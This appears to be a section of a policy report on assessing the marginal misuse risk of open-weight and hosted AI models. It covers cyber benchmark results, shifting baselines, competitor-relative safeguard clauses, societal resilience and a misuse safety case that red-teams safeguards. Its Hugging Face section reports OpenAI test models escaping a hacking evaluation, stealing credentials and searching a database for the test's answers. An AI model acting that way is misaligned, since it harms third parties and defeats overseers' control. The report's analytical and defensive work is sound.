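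The open models were also much cheaper:

| Comparison | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| Network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Each task both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Each task both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

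The last two rows are the fairer comparison, because the models did the same work. $1,000 would pay for 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An open model that is no more capable than existing models can therefore add risk if money was limiting the attacker. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

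AISI acknowledges several limits to the study. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long job. The results apply only to cybersecurity, so the "4 to 7 months" figure doesn't carry over to biology.

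The lag is also a poor guide to the size of the gap in ability. Suppose hosted models gain two points a month on some test, and an open model is eight months behind. It trails by 16 points. If hosted models speed up to five points a month and the lag shrinks to five months, the open model trails by 25. This may matter in practice, because AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with the hosted models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It says that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. (The section on resilience considers the lag as time for defenders to prepare.)

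### Kimi K3 and the models with their safeguards off

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

They used The Last Ones again, along with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

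| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable hosted models completed it in six and seven. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access and told it to attack. They call the results preliminary, partly because Moonshot AI's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

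Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models were tested with their system-level safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. The table therefore ranks the models by capability rather than by accessible capability, which is what a particular attacker could obtain in practice.

The order might be different for an ordinary attacker. Anthropic's public model Fable 5.1, for example, redirects most cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. If we treat the ExploitBench score as a rough measure of useful help, a hosted model that scores 76.2% would be only as useful as Kimi K3 if its safeguards let through 42% of that help. If they let through less, Kimi K3 would be more useful, although it is much less capable.

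The ranking can also switch back. If safeguards blocked 95% of the hosted models' 20 complete exploits, one would remain, while Kimi K3 produced none. A criminal who needs arbitrary code execution and is patient enough to keep trying would then still do better with a hosted model.

The joint assessment can't show which of these orders applies, because AISI and CAISI did not test the public versions. To find out, an assessor would have to run the same tests on those versions, with attackers of different skill levels.

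This also complicates a rule proposed by Tse and colleagues, who would reserve the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the capabilities of leading closed models. An open model far below that level could still be the most capable one that ordinary criminals can actually use. For judging the risk from these criminals, the right comparison is with other open models and with hosted models that have their safeguards in place. Kimi K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2, another open model.

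### When every release passes the test

GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model for cybersecurity in June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July. A new open model compared with the best one already available would therefore have passed more easily in August than in June. If this happens repeatedly, risk can build up even though every release passes.

Suppose a developer may publish a model if it raises the risk by no more than 10% over the best existing model. Ten releases follow, each raising the risk by 5% over the one before. Assessors correctly pass all ten, but together the releases raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

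*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls the practice a slippery slope for open-weight releases. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases go unnoticed and accumulate.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows on a small scale how publishing a model can shift the baseline for later ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI judged gpt-oss not to be "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and calls this standard a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's judgement may well have been right, but once gpt-oss was out, other developers could compare their own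 models with it, including developers that had tested much less.

Stating the limit as a percentage causes a further problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same 5% rise means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks, and recommends stating increases in absolute terms. That is good advice, but an absolute limit on each release doesn't prevent the accumulation either. If the original risk is 100 expected victims a year, the first of the ten releases adds five and the tenth adds almost eight, so a limit of ten extra victims per release would allow all ten.

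### Fixed baselines and cumulative review

One response is to keep the baseline fixed. In the example, if a developer compares each model with the original situation, the second release is 10.25% above that baseline and fails the 10% test.

Some assessors already make this kind of comparison. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers how much a model helps relative to the tools available in 2021. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk of attacks, such as ransomware against small businesses, assuming that attackers get no significant benefit from AI. It then estimates how much that risk rises when all of them use AI fully.

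A fixed baseline gets harder to measure as it ages. A study run in 2026 cannot recruit novices who have only the knowledge and tools of 2021, and the search engines its control group would use have changed. Records of recent cyberattacks already include attacks that used AI. Defences have also changed since 2021, for better or worse, so an assessor who compares today's attackers with the old baseline has to decide whether to include that change.

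The fixed baseline also serves a different purpose. In the opening example, the attack's success rate was 2% without AI, 6% with the AI already available, and 7% with the new model. Withholding the new model would prevent only the last one-point increase. The developer needs that figure to judge what its own decision would change, while the public needs the full five-point increase to judge whether AI has made the attack too easy. If the developer publishes only the smaller figure, which suits its interests, the public lacks the one it needs.

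*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state their choice. Reporting marginal risk against both baselines would be better still, and takes little extra work once somebody has estimated both figures.

Another reply is cumulative review, in which somebody regularly adds up the increases from many releases to catch a total that the separate tests miss. Suppose a regulator allows a total increase of 20% above the original risk. If each release raises the risk by 5% over the previous level, the total increase is about 16% after three releases and 22% after four, so the fourth has to wait or come with stronger safeguards.

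A shared limit also creates a problem of fairness, because once the first three developers had used up the allowance, the fourth would be restricted even if it were the most careful. Developers would therefore have a reason to release early. A single company can review its own models but can't enforce a limit on everyone's, so the reviewer would have to be a government or another body with authority over all the developers.

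Tse and colleagues suggest the smaller step of deciding in advance which changes would trigger a new evaluation. They observe that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm a model could do later, since other people can train it further. Sensible triggers would also include changes outside the model, such as the release of a cheaper model or one with complementary skills.

### Why one model's risk depends on others

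So far, we have treated the baseline as something outside the model that changes independently of it. Models can also affect each other more directly, because one model's capabilities can be transferred to another.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Distilling a hosted model can transfer some of its capability, but not its safeguards, to a model whose weights are public. The hosted model's developer may have tested every layer of its own defences without assessing this route.

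The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, but the article offers no independent proof. The Decoder also conjectures that Kimi K3 may do well on general tests and badly on hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, which would have kept most answers of that kind out of the training data.

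If that is right, a hosted model's safeguards limit what other models can learn from its outputs as well as what users get. Testing the hosted model alone would not show this benefit. But the evidence is thin. Exploit development is hard, and Kimi K3 could be weak at it for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. Going by Anthropic's dates for the June suspension, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks before Kimi K3 came out, though older Claude models could also have supplied outputs. A better test would compare several open models trained with and without the hosted model's outputs, and check whether those trained with them are weak in exactly the areas its classifiers block.

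Models can also add to each other's risk without any transfer between them. Two models with slightly different abilities could be more harmful together than either alone, according to 2024 research by Jones and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues. Suppose a harmful project has two stages, and an unaided person has a 10% chance of completing each, so a 1% chance of finishing. One model raises the chance of completing the first stage to 50% but doesn't help with the second, and another raises only the second to 50%. Either model alone raises the chance of finishing to 5%, but using both raises it to 25%.

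| Models used | First stage | Second stage | Finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| First model only | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Second model only | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Two assessors working separately would each report an increase of four percentage points. Adding these figures gives eight points, but the true increase is 24. Both models might pass a test that allows an increase of up to five points, and the mistake would not show up in either assessment.

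An assessor can partly correct for this by including existing models in the baseline. If the first model is already available, people have a 5% chance of finishing, and the second model's marginal risk is 20 percentage points. But the second developer then appears responsible for nearly all of the danger, although the two models contribute equally. If the second model had come first, its developer could not have known what would follow.

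These complications affect a capability score less than a marginal-risk estimate. Kimi K3 will still score 32.2% on ExploitBench under the same conditions, whatever other models are released. But the risk it adds can fall when a better open model appears, or rise when a new model supplies a skill it lacks.

### When rivals release without safeguards

Baselines become a matter of policy when a developer uses them to decide how well to protect its own model. OpenAI's framework allows this in a clause headed "Marginal risk". If another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it:

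- confirms rigorously that this has happened,
- judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- announces publicly that it is making the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The same framework therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous in biology and a changing one to decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether its ordinary safeguards are sufficient.

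There is a reasonable case for the clause. If criminals can easily use an unprotected model that is just as capable, strict filters on a second model may prevent very little harm while still blocking security researchers and scientists. Williams and colleagues accept that the idea is intuitive. In October 2025 they found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models in some way: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

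Their main objection is that a company can rarely know enough about a rival to use such a clause safely. It would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Developers struggle to assess the capabilities and safeguards of even their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure also has an incentive to overestimate a rival's model and underestimate its safeguards.

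Kimi K3 shows how hard the first condition is to meet. Its weak safeguards are documented, but its test results don't establish that it reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity. One way to reach that threshold is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", but the network Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders. Another is to automate both the discovery and the exploitation of useful flaws. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, and Kimi K3 never turned one into a complete attack. A company that loosened its cyber safeguards based on these results alone would not have met its own standard of proof.

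The condition about total risk is hard to meet even when the two models are equally capable. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms grow with the number of people who use poorly protected models. Their examples are mostly accidents, such as bad health advice, but casual misuse probably grows with use too, since someone who would never download an open model might try a harmful request on an assistant already on their phone.

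If several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can influence all of them. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, four companies score 90, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that scores 40. Each of the four could drop to 41 and remain "more protective" than the fifth. If a newcomer then releases one that scores 20, they could all drop again. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would apply it on its own, perhaps without knowing that the other three were about to lower their safeguards too.

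*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the related worry that if the comparison includes models competitors are expected to release, every company might behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its future is uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes stricter monitoring and isolation during training but doesn't mention the clause.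 In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The clause permits the opposite, although a company can slow its releases and still keep the option of matching a less careful rival later.

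## Judging how well society can withstand misuse

When OpenAI holds back a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, everyone else gets time to prepare for models like it. How much this helps depends on societal resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. The same ransomware might disrupt one hospital for an afternoon and close another for a month.

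### The four functions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by function. Resistance acts before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps essential services running during the shock, recovery restores normal service afterwards, and adaptation changes institutions so the next shock does less damage. One measure can serve several functions.

| Function | Against a biological attack | Against a cyberattack |
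|---|---|---|
| Resist | Companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences | Organisations ask for a second proof of identity at login |
| Absorb | Health agencies run networks that detect outbreaks early | Operators divide their networks so that they can isolate infected machines |
| Recover | Governments stockpile vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Staff restore systems from offline backups |
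| Adapt | Countries strengthen shared biosecurity rules | Victims report incidents to a body that passes on the lessons |

Some protective measures work no matter how the attacker prepared. For example, a company that receives a false invoice requesting payment into a new account can first call the supplier on a number it already has. Even a flawless message then gains the fraudsters very little. An assessor can credit the company for this check without knowing which model wrote the message.

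*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. This definition helps an assessor because it holds the capability and its spread fixed, so any change in expected harm must come from changes in society.

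Suppose criminals use an AI model to attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success shuts the victim down for ten days. Victims lose 1,000 days of operation in total. If more secure logins halve the success rate and offline backups cut each shutdown to four days, the total falls to 200 days.

That 80% reduction may not hold if the number of attacks rises. If the available specialists can restore 20 organisations a month, they can cope with 10 victims a month, but with 30 the backlog grows by 10 every month. Anyone estimating resilience therefore needs to state how many attacks they assume, and that number depends partly on how capable the models are and who has access to them.

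### What would count as evidence

There is very little evidence that any of these measures works against AI misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence sparse, and its examples of measures come from harms that didn't involve AI. It also reproduces a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey measures respondents' confidence, which may not be based on any test of recovery, such as restoring a backup.

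Spending is also a poor guide to resilience. AISI has awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience. An assessor can't tell from either sum whether a particular hospital would recover. The report also explains that such work tends to be underfunded because its benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation has much reason to pay for it.

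Direct tests are possible, though. For DNA screening, authorised testers could send suppliers orders that should raise an alarm, then count how many the suppliers stop and how many harmless orders they delay. They would need to report the results for each supplier. If nine of ten equal-sized suppliers catch 95% of such orders and the tenth doesn't screen at all, the average is 85.5%, but a buyer who knows about the tenth can order from it without being screened.

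For software, a useful measure of resilience is the share of machines still exposed some time after a fix is released. The median patching time can be very misleading. If half of all machines get the fix within a week and a fifth never get it, the median is a week or less, but attackers can still exploit a fifth of the machines.

Recovery exercises can measure how long staff take to rebuild their systems and resume essential work. They should include the organisations that the victim depends on. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A hospital that restored its own records in a day could likewise stay closed because its blood supplier was still offline.

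None of these tests requires an AI model, so assessors could run them now and use the results for many releases. They would then have to repeat some of the tests with AI-assisted attackers to see whether the results hold.

### Whether defenders can use an interval of months

Bernardi and colleagues urge society to adapt because restricting AI gets harder as more developers can build advanced systems, and because restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. But adaptation takes time, and Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers". The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* episode describes these as the time society has to adapt after someone first demonstrates a capability, typically at high cost, and before that capability becomes cheap and common.

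Toner is answering people who argue that the world has enough terrorists and other malicious actors that dangerous capabilities must not spread. She thinks using the buffer is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread.

The buffer is short in cybersecurity, where AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. If that lag held for the jump in ability AISI saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, open-weight models would match it between August and November, though AISI doesn't claim the lag will hold.

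Whether defenders can use an interval like that depends on how fast they work. Suppose they need two months to find a flaw using the new model and write a fix. After that, half of the ordinary office computers still exposed get the fix each month. For equipment that is slow to update, such as hospital scanners that staff can rarely switch off, the share is only 10%. The table gives the share still exposed when open models catch up (all the numbers are invented).

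| Interval | Office computers | Slow equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 81% |
| 6 months | 6% | 66% |
| 12 months | 0.1% | 35% |

Six months gives the offices more than enough time to install fixes but barely helps the scanners. Hospitals could gain almost as much from installing fixes faster as from having more time. Installing them at 20% a month would leave 41% exposed after six months, compared with 35% after a year at the old rate. Machines that are slow to get a fix may even be worse off once it is published, because it shows attackers where the flaw was.

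Defenders also cannot use the interval until they know about it. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months and tells nobody, outsiders have three months less to prepare.

For some attacks, the time to prepare before the capability spreads has already run out. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude vague, low-skill instructions and let it research exposed services, write the exploit code and collect the data. The models in that case were Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but according to Lawfare, the same person could now get as much automation by running Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on their own machine. Holding back the next frontier model would therefore give society no extra time to prepare for that kind of hacking.

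### Giving defenders the model first

Developers can make better use of the interval by giving defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI gives vetted defenders looser safeguards through Trusted Access for Cyber. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would widen such access through another programme, Daybreak.

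The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that new AI cyber capabilities abruptly raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, to more than eleven times the earlier number. At eleven times the rate, a team that used to receive 40 reports a month and can fix 50 would receive 440 and fall behind by 390 every month. The Singapore Consensus therefore lists faster patching as a priority. Until patching improves, some of the head start only lengthens the list of known, unfixed flaws, which attackers would have reason to steal.

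Defender-first access also has to trade breadth against security. A programme with 50 large members is easy to police but leaves out small water companies and rural hospitals. Expanding it to 50,000 members would reach more of them, but would also give criminals 50,000 accounts to steal or rent. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) lists public utilities, hospitals, financial firms and communications systems among those at greater risk as more capable systems become available. Many utilities and hospitals have few security staff, so access to a frontier model may not help them much, and they depend more on their software suppliers being members.

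*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes extending the idea of tiers to the release of weights. Developers would open a model further only when they had credible evidence that its risks could be managed, and governments would invest in public preparedness at the same time. That seems right but incomplete, because somebody would have to run tests like the ones above before preparedness could count as such evidence.

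### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a company that defends itself unusually well found that it lacked the access it needed. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, through a malicious dataset, took credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The site's own AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what came next. The team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and gave them to leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. (The models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News.)

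The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own hardware. The analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually take, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed in-house.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attack came from its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their refusals reduced for a test of their hacking ability, had escaped from the test and looked for its answers in Hugging Face's database. Nobody meant to cause harm, so this wasn't misuse in the usual sense, but it is the best-documented case of defenders facing an attack by a frontier model.

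The attack on Hugging Face involved all four functions. Resistance failed at the dataset. Hugging Face absorbed the attack fairly well, and found no tampering with its public models. Recovery took a lot of work. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem, explains on the website of the training company SANS that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell stray test code from hidden malware. To adapt, Hugging Face closed the route the agent had used and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, on any day of the week.

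David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the guardrails behind the refusals had "impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks Chinese models perform (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident.

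Hugging Face's reading is better, since providers can vet defenders instead of loosening the filter for everybody. Accounts seem to conflict on whether they do. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security chief Diana Kelley argues that no frontier provider lets verified incident responders bypass the guardrails. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for vetted defenders, though these often cover only some of their models. Both can be right if defenders have to join before an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident.

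The case shows that safeguards and resilience affect each other. An assessor who counts a strict filter only as a reduction in risk misses that it also slowed a victim's response. The case also shows that defenders don't always need the most capable model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the models it was used to investigate but was good enough, probably because reading the traces of an attack is easier than inventing one. But Hugging Face has AI specialists and spare hardware, and a reader commenting under the disclosure reasonably asked what smaller organisations were supposed to do.

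### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. It had 25 signatories at first, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't among them. More than 70 companies had soon joined, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI. Google also signed, but Anthropic did not.

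The letter concedes that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Sayash Kapoor, who also led the work on the six steps for judging marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan argue in their essay and newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting access to AI is hard to enforce and leaves society brittle, because the protection depends on nothing leaking. They would put most defences where the harm happens. For example, a model can't distinguish a marketing email from a phishing email by its text, but an email provider can see that the sender is new and the link is suspicious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's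 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which also appeared in the newsletter, compares such restrictions with nuclear nonproliferation. Nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas copying model weights requires no comparably scarce material.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on Anthropic's website a few days later. He agreed with much of it and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would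 take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Both sides have commercial interests, which don't settle who is right. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that open models make more valuable, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The letter's point that defenders need comparable models is a reason to give them access, but a hosted programme could do that without publishing the weights. The argument for open weights also depends on the claim that hosted programmes will fail the people who need them. The Hugging Face case supports that claim, but it is only one case, and providers can fix part of the problem by vetting more defenders in advance.

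Amodei says that testing before release should show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Testing can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but the answer depends just as much on how quickly hospitals install fixes and how long a vaccine takes to reach people, which testing a model can't measure.

### Where each side is right

In software, the letter's claim is strongest for organisations that control their own code and can update it quickly. They can search it for flaws before attackers see it, and one fix protects every copy that installs it. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaw. For example, DARPA, the American defence research agency, is funding work to automatically translate C programs into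 Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

The claim is much weaker for the organisations in the right-hand column of the earlier table. A flaw in a hospital scanner may go unpatched for years. An open model that finds the flaw helps attackers immediately, but it helps the hospital only when somebody can install a fix. The same release can therefore make a cloud company more secure and a hospital less secure, so an assessor who reports a single balance between attack and defence for "cyber" will be wrong about one of them.

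In biology, Amodei's worry is easier to defend because nobody can protect a population by sending out an update. Scientists have to design, test, manufacture and administer a vaccine, and AI speeds up some of those stages far more than others. If the whole process took 24 months and design took three of them, a model that made design instantaneous would still leave 21 months. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence that even the best case takes years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

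Delay also does more harm in a disease outbreak than in fixing software, because an outbreak keeps growing while people prepare, whereas each computer is safer as soon as it gets a fix. If cases double every five days, a month's delay means 64 times as many cases.

The same reasoning about stages applies to attackers, however. Lack of laboratory skill may still stop many novices, though the re-analysis of the 2025 trial makes that less reassuring. An attacker may also have to buy DNA, which gives defenders a chance to intervene that has no equivalent in hacking. Although an interval of months would be too short to develop a vaccine, governments could use it to improve DNA screening, early-warning networks and stocks of protective equipment, none of which depends on knowing which virus is coming.

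*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guesses that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. That could mean a 1% chance each year of ten million deaths, so several years without such deaths would be only weak evidence against the estimate. The paper also suggests that open models may reduce still larger risks from future AI by speeding up safety research and raising public awareness, so it doesn't treat the figure as decisive.

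Researchers could measure more of society's resilience to misuse than they have. In cybersecurity, they could run exercises in which an attacking and a defending team use the same model, and vary how many weeks earlier the defenders get it. Repeating this with a cloud company's systems and a hospital's would show how much a head start helps each. In biology, where they can't stage an attack, they can measure how long a health agency takes to notice a simulated outbreak and get equipment to the people who need it.

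## Combining the findings into one judgement of risk

An assessor who has measured the model, its safeguards and society's resilience still has to combine the findings into advice on whether to release the model. The simplest way is to multiply them.

### Multiplying the parts

Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a certain attack, and a hosted model's full help would raise each group's chance of success by two percentage points. The model's safeguards block that help in 90% of attempts. The model then adds 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. With the safeguards gone, it would add two a year. (These numbers are invented, like those in the later examples.)

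Now suppose each success does $10 million of damage, and a government programme to help victims recover would halve that. With the safeguards in place, the model adds $2 million of damage a year, of which the programme averts $1 million. Without them, the model adds $20 million, of which the programme averts $10 million. The dollar value of the programme's protection against the model therefore depends on how well the safeguards work.

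The proportion stays the same, however. The damage a model adds is

attempts × uplift × share of help that gets through × damage per success,

so halving any of the four numbers halves the result, whatever the other three are. An assessor can therefore state the proportion by which one part changes the damage without knowing the others, but needs all of them to state the amount. In this sense the parts are separable in ratios, though not in amounts.

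Ratios are enough to choose between two measures of the same kind. A recovery programme that halves the damage from each successful attack is better than an equally expensive one that cuts it by a third, however many attacks succeed. But a government deciding whether to fund either programme needs to know the amount of damage, as does a developer deciding whether to release the model.

The tenfold difference also applies only to the damage the model adds. If 3% of the groups would have succeeded without AI, there are 3.2 successes a year with the safeguards and five without them, so the programme prevents $16 million of damage a year with the safeguards and $25 million without them. If it costs $3 million a year, it is worth funding in both cases. But with the safeguards in place, a government that counted only the AI-related savings of $1 million would reject it.

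Errors multiply too, so if each of the four numbers could be half or double its true value, the true figure behind the $2 million estimate could be anywhere from $125,000 to $32 million. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because they would partly cancel. The number of attempts is probably the least certain of the four, because so little misuse has been documented. But an error in that number would change the estimate for every safeguard or recovery programme by the same factor, so their ranking would stay the same.

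### A safety case that measures safeguards in time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, develop this kind of arithmetic into a full argument that a hypothetical developer could make for releasing a hosted AI assistant. The assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is unable to help people cause harm, and instead has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a stated threshold.

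The actor is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if he spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation needs seven inputs, from three sources:

- Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts a year, the damage per success, how long people keep trying, and the chance of success after any given time without the assistant.
- With the help of capability tests, the experts also estimate the chance of success after any given time with an unprotected assistant, and how many harmful requests a novice would make in a given time.
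- Tests of the safeguards show how much time a person loses in getting round them, for any number of requests.

For the safeguard tests, experts write a set of requests that represents the route to the harm, and testers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer. The results give a curve for each tester that relates the time spent to the number of requests fulfilled. Banning testers would keep interrupting the work, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team determines how much time to add by testing how hard it is to get a new account.

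The developer first calculates the risk without the assistant. It averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time people spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success:

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people spend. (The published formula for this step contains the unprotected assistant's curve, apparently by mistake.)

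The developer then repeats the calculation for the assistant with its safeguards, adding the time needed to evade them. If a novice would have a 5% chance of success after ten weeks with the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes 12 weeks, he reaches 5% after 22 weeks. The assistant's contribution to risk is the second result minus the first.

Measuring safeguards by the time they add, as Clymer and colleagues do, shows a weakness in the simple multiplication. Suppose every attacker gives up after 20 weeks, and a project takes 30 weeks unaided but ten with the unprotected assistant. Safeguards that add 12 weeks bring the total to 22, so everyone gives up and the safeguards block all of the help. Then the developer upgrades the assistant, and the project takes only six weeks without safeguards. If the safeguards still add 12 weeks, the total is now 18, and nobody gives up.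 The safeguards' test result is the same, but the share of help they block has fallen from 100% to zero. A result such as "blocks help in 90% of attempts" therefore depends on the model and the attackers as well as on the safeguards.

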